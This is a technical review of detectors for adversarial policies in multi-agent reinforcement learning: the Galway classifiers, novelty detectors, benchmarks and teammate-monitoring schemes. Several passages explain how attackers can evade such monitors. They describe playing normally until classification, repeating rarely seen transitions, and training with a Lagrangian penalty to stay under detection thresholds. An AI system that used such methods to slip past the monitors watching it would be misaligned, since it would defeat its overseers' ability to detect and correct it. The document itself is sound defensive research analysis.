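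| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observations | Adversarial | 90.4% | 0% | 9.6% |
| Observations | Ordinary | 98.1% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Activations | Adversarial | 92.4% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Activations | Ordinary | 95.3% | 2.6% | 1.9% |

With activations, the detection rate fell to 92.4% from 98.4% in the earlier live test, even though the goalies were the same. Still, these are good results for a small network with default settings.

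Caulfield Curley and colleagues prefer activations because a car will never have exact measurements of every joint in a pedestrian's body, but it always has access to its own network's activations. They also expect activation classifiers to transfer more easily to other tasks. This is less convincing because the 42nd unit of one trained network generally doesn't correspond to the 42nd unit of another, so a new victim would probably need a newly trained classifier.

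They also shuffled the values of one feature at a time to test which observations the classifier relies on. Shuffling a single feature never changed the accuracy by much more than one percentage point, so an adversary could not hide just by correcting the movement of one joint. Rotation of the right shoulder was among the more important features, and the team took this to mean that odd shoulder movements help disrupt the kicker. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because a movement can distinguish the adversary without disrupting the kicker.

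### Clear separation or heavy overlap

The two teams appear to disagree about how much the victim's activations differ between adversarial and normal opponents. Gleave and colleagues plotted the activations and found a clear separation between adversarial, random and normal opponents. Caulfield Curley and colleagues made the same kind of plot for the same game, found heavy overlap between adversarial and normal play, and concluded that the attacks imitate normal behaviour with small changes.

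Both plots use *t-SNE*, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a flat page so that close neighbours tend to stay close. It does not preserve distances in general, and the picture depends on a setting called perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours considered for each point. Gleave and colleagues tried eight values and kept the one that gave the clearest picture. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that such a plot does not always reveal how strongly the original data cluster or how extreme the outliers are. In one example, the plot shows a shapeless blob even though the original data divide easily into two groups. So neither plot is good evidence about overlap among the 128 activations.

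The data also differ. Gleave and colleagues plotted 5,000 steps per opponent for one kicker, while the Galway dataset contains three separately trained kickers and three goalies of each kind. If the Galway plot pools them all, differences between the kickers could easily obscure differences between the goalies.

The numerical results are easier to reconcile. Gleave and colleagues compared averages over thousands of steps, whereas the random forest classified each step separately. They also noticed that the victim's activations were most widely scattered against the adversary, less so against the random opponent, and least against normal opponents. Wider scatter can produce a large difference in average likelihood even when the distributions overlap a lot.

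Suppose normal activations have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and adversarial ones have mean 0 and standard deviation 3. Under a model of normal play, the average log-likelihood is much higher for normal steps (−1.4) than for adversarial steps (−5.4). Yet about half of the adversarial activations fall between −2 and 2, where 95% of normal ones lie. If the two kinds of step are equally common, the best possible rule would classify only 74% of single steps correctly. With eight independent steps from the same opponent, the best rule would correctly judge whether the opponent is adversarial 98% of the time.

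These percentages are close to the 71% and 98% that Caulfield Curley and colleagues found. The match is partly luck, since real steps are not independent and an LSTM can also use their order. But the example shows how evidence too weak to classify one step can add up to enough to classify a whole game. It also casts doubt on the researchers' view that the attacks consist of normal behaviour with small changes, because single steps can overlap heavily with normal ones even when the adversary's behaviour as a whole is very different.

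### Ignoring the goalie after an alarm

When the classifier detected an adversary, Caulfield Curley and colleagues masked the kicker's view of the goalie for the rest of the game. The kickers' average win rate against adversarial goalies rose from 55.3% to 72.1% when the classifier used observations, and to 72.5% when it used activations. The weakest of the nine pairings of kicker and goalie improved most. With the observation-based classifier, the lowest win rate rose from 24.8% to 58.8%.

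The alarm often comes early enough to help, and the adversary's effect on the kicker is at least partly reversible a third of the way through a game. The team did not compare this with a kicker masked from the first step, which would have shown how many games the kicker loses because of the delay.

The gain is reliable as a comparison within one experiment, but the win rates differ from those reported elsewhere. According to slides by Gleave and colleagues, the adversarial goalie won 93% of games against a typical kicker, and an ordinary goalie won 80%. The Galway kickers won more than half of their games against adversaries even without masking. One reason is that six of the nine pairings matched a kicker with an adversary that had trained against a different kicker. But even in the worst pairing, the kicker won more than 20% of its games, which is the most it could have won against an ordinary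 goalie in the slides, so the two experiments must also have differed in some other way.

Masking does the kickers little harm here for two reasons. First, as Gleave explained to Filan, the adversarial goalie isn't trying to block the ball, so a kicker that cannot see it can still do fairly well. Second, the mask seldom comes on against ordinary goalies. It came on in 2.6% of ordinary games when the detector used activations, and in none of 4,500 when it used observations. The team did not report how the modified kickers performed against ordinary goalies, but at these rates masking could have lost them at most 2.6 wins in every hundred games.

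In You Shall Not Pass, a false alarm would do much more harm, because a masked runner cannot dodge an ordinary blocker. When Safe RL Team repeated the masking test, the runner's win rate against an ordinary blocker dropped from 50.9% to 19.3% (a table in the same write-up lists 48.9% and 25.1%).

How a team implements the mask also matters. Safe RL Team's mask failed in Kick and Defend, where one kicker's win rate against ordinary goalies fell from about 58% to less than 5%. The team attributes this to the observation giving the goalie's position relative to the kicker. If that relative position stays fixed while the kicker moves, the goalie seems to move with the kicker. According to Safe RL Team, Gleave and colleagues had updated the relative position as the victim moved.

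Outside games, ignoring the other party is often dangerous, so a system with a novelty detector would need a different fallback. For example, a car that responded to a pedestrian's strange movements by assuming the pedestrian had not moved might be more dangerous than a car with no detector.

### How many alarms are genuine

Half of the games in the Galway experiment were adversarial, but a deployed agent would presumably meet adversaries much less often. If p is the share of opponents that are adversaries, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are genuine is

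p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

With activations, the detector flags 92.4% of adversaries (d) and 2.6% of other opponents (f). When half of the opponents are adversaries, 97% of its alarms are genuine. If only one opponent in 1,000 is an adversary, then 100,000 opponents include 100 adversaries. The detector catches about 92 of them but also raises about 2,600 false alarms against the other 99,900, so only about 3% of its alarms are genuine.

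Whether this matters depends on how much a false alarm hurts the kicker. Masking after an activation alarm raised the kickers' win rate against adversaries by about 17 percentage points. With one adversary per 1,000 opponents, that gain amounts to 0.17 extra wins per 1,000 games, while the detector raises 26 false alarms. Masking would then be worthwhile only if it caused fewer than about one extra loss per 150 false alarms. This seems unlikely, since a masked kicker plays worse against ordinary goalies.

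The observation classifier does better because it raised no false alarms in 4,500 ordinary games. But assuming the games were independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in 1,500, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, only about 58% of alarms would be genuine. The larger uncertainty is that the 4,500 games involved just three ordinary goalies, and the classifier had trained on games against all three. The sumo results suggest that a fourth goalie could look quite different.

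The rate of one in 1,000 is only an illustration, and a fixed rate may be the wrong model for attacks. An attacker who finds a winning adversary has good reason to reuse it, so a system might see no attacks for months and then many. If about one opponent in 37 were an adversary, half of the activation classifier's alarms would be genuine. A defender could therefore learn more from a sudden rise in alarms than from any single alarm.

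### Known attacks and new ones

The LSTM learned from games against the same three adversarial goalies that it later had to detect in new games. The results therefore show that a classifier can recognise known attacks, but not whether it would recognise a new one.

The density model learns only from normal play. A two-class classifier such as the LSTM learns a boundary between normal play and the attacks in its training data, and an unfamiliar attack may fall on either side. Suppose that normal activations centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, known attacks centre on 4, and the classifier's boundary is at 2. A new attack with an activation of −6 falls on the normal side, further from the boundary than almost any normal step. A density model fitted to normal play would give the same attack a score of 18.9, compared with about 1.4 for a typical normal step.

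The classifier has an advantage against attacks it was trained on because it can use small differences between those attacks and normal play, and ignore unusual features unrelated to them. A novelty detector is trained without examples of attacks, so it can't learn which unusual features matter.

In one experiment, Caulfield Curley and colleagues added a third kind of opponent, a goalie that took random actions. They added 500 of these games to the data and retrained the LSTM with three classes. It still separated ordinary play from the other two accurately, but it had trouble telling random goalies from adversarial ones and, using activations, was right only 68% of the time. The team argues, reasonably for a penalty shootout, that this hardly matters because random opponents are rare and a masked kicker can safely ignore one.

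The confusion suggests that the classifier mostly detects uncoordinated movement, rather than whatever about the adversary disrupts the kicker. This might help it catch new attacks that involve flailing on the ground, but it would not help against an adversary that trips its victim, like the one Gleave and colleagues obtained after fine-tuning the runner. Because the LSTM had trained on random games, the experiment also doesn't show how it would classify an opponent of a kind absent from its training data. A simple first test would have been to train on two of the adversarial goalies and test on the third.

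A defender can also combine the two approaches. Lischke, Rahman and colleagues did this in *LSTM-Based Anomalous Behavior Detection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for cooperative teams in which an attacker controls one member. Their first LSTM learns from labelled examples of normal and compromised behaviour, and sends anything it flags to a person. A second stage, which predicts the actions of normal agents, checks whatever the first did not flag. The combination missed fewer attacks than any of the single classifiers they tested. However, because the second stage can only add alarms, its false alarms add to those of the first. Half of the examples used to train the single classifiers were also attacks, a much higher share than most real systems would face.

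None of the attackers in these experiments tried to avoid detection. Caulfield Curley and colleagues propose penalising the adversary during training whenever a classifier can tell it from a normal player, and expect this to produce behaviour more like feinting in sport. They did not test the penalty, which they call a natural extension in *Know Your Enemy* (2023), a shorter account of the same work.

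An attacker could also exploit their live system without any such training. As they describe it, the system classifies an opponent as soon as an average crosses either threshold. In the earlier live test, the observation classifier recognised ordinary goalies after about 36% of the game on average. An adversary could play like an ordinary goalie until then and drop to the ground afterwards. Checking for the whole game would remove this weakness but give the detector more opportunities to raise a false alarm.

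## General novelty detectors for reinforcement learning agents

A general novelty detector needs only recordings of the agent's normal operation, so a defender can fit one before anyone has attacked, whereas the Galway classifier has to be trained on recordings of attacks. Researchers have built many such detectors for reinforcement learning agents, mainly to catch faulty sensors and motors and changed physics. An adversarial opponent causes none of these, so whether a detector catches it depends on what the detector measures.

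### Uncertainty, random targets and density

According to Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, Sedlmeier and colleagues proposed the first practical detector for reinforcement learning agents. It relies on the agent's own uncertainty, which should be high where the agent has had little data. One way to measure this is to make K slightly different versions of the agent's value network, which estimates future reward, by switching off different random units each time. The score is the variance of their estimates:

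z(s) = (1/K) · Σ_k (Q_k(s, b) − Q̄(s, b))²

Here Q_k(s, b) is version k's estimate of the future reward from taking action b in state s, and Q̄ is the average over all versions. The estimates 9, 10, 11, 10 and 10 give a score of 0.4, while 2, 18, 10, 5 and 15 have the same average but give 35.6.

The score measures disagreement between the versions, so it can be low when they all agree on a wrong answer. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, tested an uncertainty detector on a simulated four-legged robot. It was good at identifying states the robot had rarely visited in training, with an AUC of 0.877. When they changed the strength of the robot's motors instead, the AUC was 0.376, so the detector tended to rate the altered robot as more normal than the unaltered one. An opponent that made its victim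 confidently wrong could also get a low score.

*Random network distillation*, which researchers first used to reward agents for exploring, separates novelty from the agent's task. A network f with fixed random weights turns each state into a list of numbers. A second network g learns to reproduce those numbers on normal states, and the score is its error:

z(s) = ‖g(s) − f(s)‖²

The numbers themselves are meaningless. But g has practised copying them only on normal states, so its error is usually larger elsewhere.

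A third option is to estimate the density of normal data, either in the raw observations or in a representation that a network has learned, as in the Gaussian mixture fitted to the victim's activations. The simplest version uses a single Gaussian with mean m and covariance C and scores a vector h by its *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures distance from the mean in units of normal variation:

z(h) = (h − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − m)

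*Kernel density estimation* is more flexible than the Mahalanobis distance, because it places a small bump of probability on every recorded normal point and adds the bumps up. It works less well in high dimensions, where even a large dataset leaves most of the space empty. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared both methods on several tasks. On a moon lander that observes eight numbers, kernel density had the higher AUC, 0.816 against 0.753. On a humanoid that observes 45, kernel density had an AUC of 0.666 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.959. The kickers in the Galway experiment observed 384 numbers.

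### Prediction error and time-series features

The detectors above score one state at a time. Haider and colleagues introduced a different kind in 2023, the *probabilistic ensemble dynamics model* (PEDM), which scores what happens between two states. Several networks learn to predict the next state from the current state and the agent's action. Each network outputs a bell curve, from which the detector draws sample predictions. In the version that Mittag and colleagues used in OOD-RL-Bench, the score is the smallest error among all the samples:

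z_t = min over m, k of ‖s_{t+1} − ŝ_{t+1}^(m,k)‖²

where ŝ^(m,k) is the k-th sample from network m. A fault can raise this score even if every individual state looks ordinary. If a lander fires its left engine and drifts the wrong way, its new position may be one that it has visited many times, but not after that action.

Nasvytis and colleagues argue that one-step prediction misses disturbances that are small at each step but related over time, such as the error from a smudge on a camera lens. Their detector, DEXTER, takes the last ten values of each number in the observation and computes 794 statistics from them, including the median, the number of peaks and how closely each value resembles earlier ones. It then scores these statistics with an *isolation forest*, which splits the data at random places until each point is alone. Unusual points need fewer splits. With D numbers in the observation,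 the score is

z_t = (1/D) · Σ_d 2^(−h_d / c)

where h_d is the average number of splits needed to isolate the current window of number d, and c is the average for a sample of that size.

To test this, Nasvytis and colleagues trained agents with random noise that was independent from step to step. Partway through an episode, they made each step's noise resemble an earlier step's, without making it larger. In the simplest setting, where the observation contained only noise, PEDM was close to chance, with AUCs of 0.51 and 0.50, while DEXTER scored 0.89 and 0.83. The ranking reversed with strong changes to physics. When a large constant force acted on a cart balancing a pole, PEDM had an AUC of 1.0 and DEXTER 0.56.

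DEXTER may need far fewer than its 794 statistics. Aljaafari and colleagues kept only two, the average of the window and the similarity of its last value to the earlier ones. Their detector uses about 600 times less computation, and they report an average accuracy gain of about five percentage points over strong alternatives. They conclude that many kinds of anomaly leave similar simple traces, but another possible explanation is that the standard test anomalies are just simple.

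Both detectors score each number in the observation separately and average the results. This could be a weakness against adversarial opponents, because a blocker's joints might each move normally but in an unusual combination. In the Galway experiment, no single feature of the goalie contributed much to the classifier's decisions, which suggests the evidence was spread over many features.

### What the conformal guarantee assumes

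Prashant and colleagues also predict transitions, but add a statistical guarantee. Their detector uses a *conditional variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses the new state s′ into a short code and rebuilds it, with the previous state s as extra input. The network learns to rebuild transitions that are common in training, so a large error suggests an unusual one. Five such networks, starting from different random weights, each rebuild s′ as ŝ′_i, with error r_i = ‖s′ − ŝ′_i‖².

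The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a method that compares a new score with scores from a calibration set. Prashant and colleagues run the agent in its training environment and collect the errors. For a chosen δ, they set the threshold q_δ so that a fraction δ of these errors fall below it. The detector raises an alarm if all five new errors are at least q_δ. According to the paper, this guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ.

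However, the calibration set contains only normal transitions, so it can only determine how often normal transitions trigger an alarm. If δ = 0.05, about 95% of normal errors lie above the threshold, so a detector with one network would flag about 95% of normal transitions. It would also flag at least 95% of abnormal transitions if their errors tend to be at least as large as normal ones, but normal data cannot confirm this assumption. A detector that flagged 95% of all transitions at random would offer the same guarantee.

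Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate, and they use five networks to reduce it. Requiring all five to agree makes false alarms rarer but also weakens the guarantee. By a simple bound, the five-network detector flags between 75% and 95% of normal transitions at δ = 0.05, and the guaranteed detection rate falls to 75%. A defender could instead choose δ = 0.95 to keep false alarms to 5% or less, but then the same reasoning guarantees almost no detection.

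The calibration transitions must also represent normal operation after deployment. A harmless new opponent can break this condition, as with the sumo wrestlers.

The detector can still perform well despite this, since its AUC does not depend on the threshold. When Prashant and colleagues tested it on altered environments, it had the best average AUC in all four tasks, between 0.733 and 0.814. DEXTER did better in three of the four when the agent's actions were randomly changed. But the guarantee does not protect against an adaptive attacker, who would look for harmful transitions with small errors.

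### Nine faults on a moon lander

OOD-RL-Bench, a July 2026 benchmark, compares eight of these methods on one task, in which a trained agent lands a simulated spacecraft. Mittag and colleagues fitted every detector to 30 normal runs, then recorded 20 runs with each of nine faults. The faults began a third of the way through each run.

Mittag and colleagues compared each faulty run with a normal run at the same time step. Many detectors give higher scores late in a run even when nothing is wrong, so comparing the steps after a fault with those before it can make a useless detector look good. One detector, which measures how fast neighbouring trajectories diverge, had an AUC of 0.90 with the before-and-after comparison but 0.54 with the same-time comparison. Tests with adversarial opponents need a similar control, because adversarial games can last much longer than ordinary ones, as they did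 in the Galway data.

For each fault, the table lists the detector with the highest AUC, that detector's average delay in steps, and the detector with the shortest delay. A delay of 334 means the detector never raised an alarm.

| Fault | Highest AUC | Delay | Shortest delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise in the readings | Time-series features, 0.999 | 0.1 | Same detector |
| Readings randomly set to zero | Time-series features, 0.998 | 0.9 | Same detector |
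| Readings shuffled in time | Time-series features, 0.999 | 0 | Same detector |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Kernel density, 0.997 | 0 | Mahalanobis, 0 (AUC 0.981) |
| Readings arrive late | PEDM, 0.697 | 323 | Time-series features, 73 (AUC 0.533) |
| Engine repeats an old command | Kernel density, 0.919 | 45 | Mahalanobis, 32 (AUC 0.889) |
| All movements amplified | PEDM, 0.927 | 297 | Time-series features, 27 (AUC 0.899) |
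| Movements amplified only when the main engine fires | PEDM, 0.636 | 334 | Cumulative sum, 146 (AUC 0.470) |
| Amplification that grows gradually | PEDM, 0.869 | 326 | Time-series features, 81 (AUC 0.799) |

The time-series detector here, a simpler relative of DEXTER, catches corrupted readings almost immediately. PEDM is best when the physics changes, but it rarely detects the change in time when its threshold is set at the highest normal score. Kernel density does best with the stuck engine, even though it has no information about engines, because the lander soon drifts into places where it does not normally go. This is relevant to adversarial opponents because they also push the victim into unfamiliar states. However, the result depends on the drift, and an attacker might win without causing much drift.

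The follow-up study by the same team compared fifteen detectors on six tasks, with ten separately trained agents for each. PEDM's average delay was only 12.5 steps, but that average covers only four of the nine kinds of fault: noisy readings, readings set to zero, a sudden shift in all readings and stuck controls. The threshold was also much lower, so about 5% of normal steps raised an alarm. A detector that fired at random on 5% of steps would have an average delay of about 19 steps, so PEDM's short delay is less impressive than it seems. In four of the six tasks, an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so a full normal run would produce around 50 false alarms.

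A new detector in the follow-up compares how predictable each transition is forwards and backwards in time. It had the highest AUC, 0.958 against PEDM's 0.917, but Mittag and colleagues found no significant loss in AUC when they removed the backwards part. Much of the benefit came from simpler changes, such as averaging the score over the last 20 steps, which raised the AUC by 0.040 for faults of medium severity but added a delay of four steps. This fits the Galway result, where the adversary could be detected much more reliably from a sequence of steps than from a single step.

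None of the nine faults involves an opponent, because the lander flies alone. The six tasks in the follow-up also involve a single agent, and Nasvytis et al. and Prashant et al. tested only noise, altered actions and altered physics. Of the detector families described here, only density models have a reported test on adversarial policies. Gleave et al. and the team that re-implemented their test compared average likelihoods but did not build an alarm. The studies of uncertainty scores, PEDM, time-series features and the conditional autoencoder discussed above include no adversarial policies. Neither version of the benchmark includes random network distillation.

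Of the nine faults, the one that amplifies movements only when the main engine fires is probably the most like an opponent, since a good blocker also interferes only at certain moments. This fault was the hardest to detect.

### Dynamics with and without the opponent's action

A more basic reason to doubt that results on broken physics carry over is that an adversarial policy does not change the physics. The *joint dynamics* are the Markov game's transition function, T(s′ | s, a, b), which depends on both the opponent's action a and the victim's action b. Replacing an ordinary blocker with an adversarial one changes how the blocker chooses a, but it does not change T. A detector that receives both agents' actions and has a perfect model of the joint dynamics would therefore predict every transition exactly as well as before.

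The runner's own experience does change. If the opponent's policy is μ, the *victim-experienced dynamics* are

T_μ(s′ | s, b) = Σ_a μ(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

This is the same averaging that let the attacker treat a frozen victim as part of the environment, with the roles exchanged.

Suppose a runner tries to pass an opponent on the left. The runner always stops if the opponent blocks and always gets through otherwise. The opponent blocked 10% of the time in training and blocks 60% in the attack. A detector scores each outcome as −log of the outcome's predicted probability.

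With the joint dynamics, the detector conditions on whether the opponent blocked. It predicts a stop with probability 1 after a block and a successful pass with probability 1 otherwise. Every outcome scores 0 in both training and the attack, so the AUC is 0.5.

With the victim-experienced dynamics, the detector predicts a stop with probability 0.1, so a stop scores 2.30 and a pass scores 0.11. The average score is 0.33 in training and 1.42 in the attack, so the score helps distinguish the two. A single attempt is still weak evidence (AUC 0.75) because both outcomes occurred in training. Ten independent attempts provide much stronger evidence. An alarm at four or more stops out of ten would catch 94.5% of attacks and flag 1.3% of normal cases.

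Adding the opponent's action therefore makes the model more accurate but makes the detector worse at catching hostile opponents. This conflicts with the usual advice for detecting physical faults, which is to give the model as much relevant information as possible. A defender who wants to detect both physical faults and hostile opponents may need two models, one that takes the opponent's action as input and one that doesn't. Because the attack changes only the opponent's policy μ, a detector could also model μ directly by predicting the opponent's actions.

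Real detectors differ from this example in several ways, and not all of them favour the attacker. A learned model of the joint dynamics is accurate only near its training data. If the adversary lies contorted on the ground, the model must predict movements that were rare in that data, and its errors will probably rise even though the physics is the same. The prediction error then indirectly measures how unfamiliar the states are. An opponent that stays within familiar states would not raise the error.

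PEDM's scoring rule is also poor at detecting when a possible outcome has become too frequent, because it uses only the smallest error among the samples. Suppose its networks could represent both outcomes accurately, so that one sample in ten showed the runner stopping. With 20 samples, at least one would show a stop 88% of the time, and a real stop would then score zero. In fact, each network outputs a single bell curve, which cannot represent two separate outcomes and has to stretch across both. In the follow-up study, Mittag and colleagues describe the same problem for models that leave out the agent's own action. The predictions become so broad that abnormal outcomes can fall inside them.

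In their tests, adding the agent's own action raised the AUC by only 0.010. They attribute the small gain to the agents' nearly deterministic policies, since the state alone nearly determined the action. An opponent's actions may vary much more, so averaging over them could hide more information.

The time between observations also affects how well a detector can tell the two blockers apart. The runner observes the blocker's joint positions directly. Over a very short step, the blocker's next position depends mostly on its current position and momentum, and little on the command it has just given its joints. The victim-experienced dynamics over one step may therefore barely differ between the two blockers, even if the blockers behave quite differently over a second. Predicting further ahead should separate them better. Prashant and colleagues found that predicting two steps ahead made detection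 more accurate but slower for the faults they studied.

### An attacker that changes strategy

The closest to a direct test of this argument comes from computer security. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024) monitored a trained agent that defends a simulated company network. The attacker starts on one user's machine and tries to reach a critical server using one of two strategies. Meander takes over every machine in one part of the network before moving to the next, while B_line uses full knowledge of the network to go straight for the server.

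The defender cannot observe the attacker's actions, so the monitor has to learn the victim-experienced dynamics. Because states and actions are discrete, it does this by counting how often each state followed each combination of state and defensive action in training. It flags a transition that never occurred in training or whose probability is below a threshold ρ. Samaddar and colleagues recorded 10,000 episodes of 100 steps against each attack strategy and fitted a separate monitor for each strategy.

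The number of false alarms was very sensitive to the threshold ρ. With ρ = 0, the monitor flags only transitions that never occurred in training, and it raised an alarm in 15 of 1,000 normal episodes against Meander and 1 of 1,000 against B_line. With ρ = 0.00001, it raised an alarm in all 1,000 Meander episodes and 782 of the B_line ones, apparently because almost every episode in this network contains a rare transition. Samaddar and colleagues therefore used ρ = 0 from then on.

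They then let the attacker begin with Meander and change to B_line at a random moment. They report that the monitor raised an alarm at the next step. The system then restored the affected machine to a safe state and switched to a defence trained against B_line, after which play looked normal again. When they removed both the defence and the monitor for B_line, the remaining monitor still detected the change promptly, but it flagged many more transitions per episode because it did not cover the states and transitions that B_line produces.

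This is good evidence that a change in an opponent's behaviour can be visible in the victim's transitions even when the environment's rules stay the same, but it is weaker evidence about detection rates. With the safe response in place, the monitor flagged zero to two transitions per episode. In the episodes with none, either the monitor missed the change or the change came too late to matter, and the paper does not separate these cases.

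B_line is also a fixed strategy that nobody trained against this defender or its monitor. With ρ = 0, a transition that occurred once in the training data never raises an alarm, however often an attacker repeats it. Applied to the runner, this monitor would raise no alarm against the opponent that blocks 60% of the time, because stops had already occurred in training. An adversary could look for harmful transitions that were rare in training and cause them repeatedly. Raising ρ would not fix this, given what happened at 0.00001. A better monitor would count how often rare transitions occur over a whole episode instead of reacting to a single one.

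### Unfamiliar images that an attacker has optimised

The same problem arose earlier in image classification, where the attackers did take the detector into account. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) studied classifiers that sort small photographs into ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. An unfamiliar image might show a mushroom or a handwritten digit. They tested two leading detectors of the time, both of which flag an image as unfamiliar when the classifier's confidence is low. They set the thresholds so that 95% of familiar images passed.

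The detectors did reasonably well on ordinary unfamiliar images. One of them, ODIN, caught more than 78% in every dataset that Sehwag and colleagues tried. They then adjusted the pixels of each unfamiliar image slightly to make the classifier confident in a category of their choice. With changes of at most 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, ODIN missed between 69% and 82% of the altered photographs and digits. With changes of up to 16, it missed between 97% and 99.8%. The other detector, which relies on a classifier specially trained to be unsure about unfamiliar images, missed up to 47.5%. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that their attack was less effective against this detector, so a better attack might have made it miss more.

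The detectors failed because making the classifier confident in the wrong answer also removed the low confidence they relied on. The results varied with the attack's starting point and the network. When the attack started from random noise, ODIN missed only 4.2% with one network but close to 100% with another.

Evading a detector should be harder for an adversarial opponent than for an attacker who alters images. Sehwag and colleagues could alter every pixel and calculate which change would help most. An adversarial blocker can change the runner's observation only by moving its body, and has to learn by trial and error what works. Beating the runner and evading the detector may also require different behaviour. The adversaries that Gleave and colleagues trained made their victims' activations more unusual, so a detector based on activations would work against such an attacker unless the attacker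 changed its behaviour. The two goals are more closely aligned, as they are for images, when the detector is based on the victim's uncertainty, because an opponent that leads the victim to choose a bad action with confidence both harms the victim and lowers the novelty score.

Here too, a detector's success on ordinary unfamiliar inputs is a poor guide to its success on inputs that someone has searched for. The faults in OOD-RL-Bench, such as a stuck engine, are of the ordinary kind, because nobody has searched for versions that the detector misses.

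Sehwag and colleagues also found a partial remedy, which was to give the classifier an extra category for unfamiliar images and train it on optimised examples, using 5,000 photographs from one outside dataset. The share of optimised images from that dataset that the classifier put in the attacker's chosen category fell from 44.9% to 7.4%, and the training also helped against optimised images from other datasets. A defender of the runner could similarly train adversaries to evade a novelty detector and then refit the detector to catch them. The defender would also need to test the refitted detector against new adversaries, because the runner that Gleave and colleagues retrained against one adversary lost to the next.

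## Watching whether another agent acts as predicted

An adversarial opponent chooses its actions differently from an ordinary one, so its actions are the most direct place to look for an attack. A detector can learn to predict another agent's next action and raise an alarm when the agent keeps doing something else. Researchers have developed this idea mainly for cooperative teams, where an attacker takes control of one member and uses it to make the team fail. In this setting, the victims are the other members, whose policies stay fixed.

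### Scoring a teammate's actions

*Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) describes such a detector for agents that choose from a short list of actions. After the team is trained, each agent gets a recurrent network for each teammate, trained on normal games to predict that teammate's actions. The network takes as input what the observing agent has seen and done so far in the episode, and outputs a probability p(a) for each action a that the teammate could take next. It has no access to the teammate's own observations, so it must infer the teammate's likely situation from the observer's viewpoint.

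When the teammate acts, the observer scores the action a_t as

z_t = log( p_t(a_t) / max_a p_t(a) )

The score is 0 for the most likely action and negative for any other. The observer averages the scores over the last w steps and raises an alarm if this average, the *normality score*, falls below a threshold.

Suppose that a soldier in a battle game takes five actions and that the threshold is −1:

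| Step | Probability of the action taken | Highest probability | z | Average so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.51 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.80 | −2.77 | −0.82 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.90 | −3.81 | −1.42 |

The alarm comes at step 5. With a window of two steps, the average would already be −1.64 at step 4. But normal teammates also sometimes do unlikely things, and a short window gives each unlikely action more weight, so the defender has to lower the threshold to avoid false alarms. In a StarCraft task with a false-alarm rate of 1%, Kazari and colleagues found that short windows made detection slower overall.

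Dividing by the highest probability adjusts the score for the predictor's uncertainty. If five actions are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.2 and scores 0. Without the division, each would score −1.61, and a teammate in an unpredictable situation would look suspicious whatever it did. However, an attacker can also do anything in such a situation without lowering its score. An agent that always takes the most likely action also scores 0, the maximum, even if the normal agent varies its play.

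### Tests with compromised teammates

Kazari and colleagues tested the detector in two StarCraft battles with teams of five and ten, a chase in which three hunters pursue one prey, and a foraging task in which five agents collect food on a grid. The attacker controlled one agent while the others watched it, and an alarm from any observer counted. The rates refer to whole episodes.

The first attacker learned to minimise the team's reward without taking the detector into account. The detector's AUC was 1 in both battles, 0.980 in the chase and 0.979 in foraging. A second attack disturbed the compromised agent's observations so that its own policy chose harmful actions. The detector uses only the agent's actions, so it needs no information about the type of attack. Its AUC against the second attack was 0.999 in both battles, 0.960 in the chase and 0.873 in foraging.

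Detection was also fast in the larger battle, taking fewer than 10 steps on average in episodes of up to 150, with almost no false alarms. In the chase, it took up a larger share of the 25-step episodes, because the hunters have only five actions and their first moves are close to random.

An independent test gave weaker results. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same detector on eight team tasks and reported its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are genuine (1 is perfect). The detector scored 0.82 to 0.92 against an attack on every agent at once, but 0.36 to 0.71 against an attack that chose a single agent to disturb at each step, even though this second attack had not trained against the detector. Against the second attack, the detector scored lowest in the two tasks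 with the largest teams, possibly because an attack that moves from agent to agent leaves few abnormal actions in any one agent's average. F1 depends on the threshold and on how common attacks are, so these scores can't be converted directly into AUCs, but they suggest that the near-perfect results depend on the attacker staying with one agent.

### Putting a price on suspicious actions

Kazari and colleagues then considered an adaptive attacker that knows every observer's predictions and thresholds. They call an attack "expectedly undetectable" if the expected normality score c_t never falls below the threshold β. With a single observer, the attacker's problem is to

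maximise E[ Σ_t γ^(t−1) · (−R_t) ] subject to E[c_t] ≥ β at every step t

where R_t is the team's reward and γ the discount factor.

This is hard to solve directly, because each c_t depends on many earlier steps. They therefore replace the separate constraints with one on the discounted total:

E[ Σ_t γ^(t−1) · z_t ] ≥ β / (1 − γ)

The right-hand side is the total that a constant score of β would produce. An attack that satisfies every original constraint also satisfies this one. But an attack can satisfy this one and still violate some of the original constraints, because good behaviour early in the episode can offset bad behaviour later.

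A *Lagrangian* adds the constraint to the attacker's reward as a weighted term. The attacker receives −R_t + λ·z_t at each step, where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 sets how heavily suspicious behaviour is penalised. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise this reward. After each round of training, λ goes up if the discounted total of z_t fell below the limit, and down if it was above the limit.

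For example, suppose the compromised agent has three options. The expected action does no damage and scores 0. An action half as likely does 1 unit of damage and scores −0.69. An action one-fiftieth as likely does 3 units and scores −3.91. If the attacker considers only the current step, it prefers the most damaging action when λ is below 0.62, the milder one when λ is between 0.62 and 1.44, and the expected action when λ is higher.

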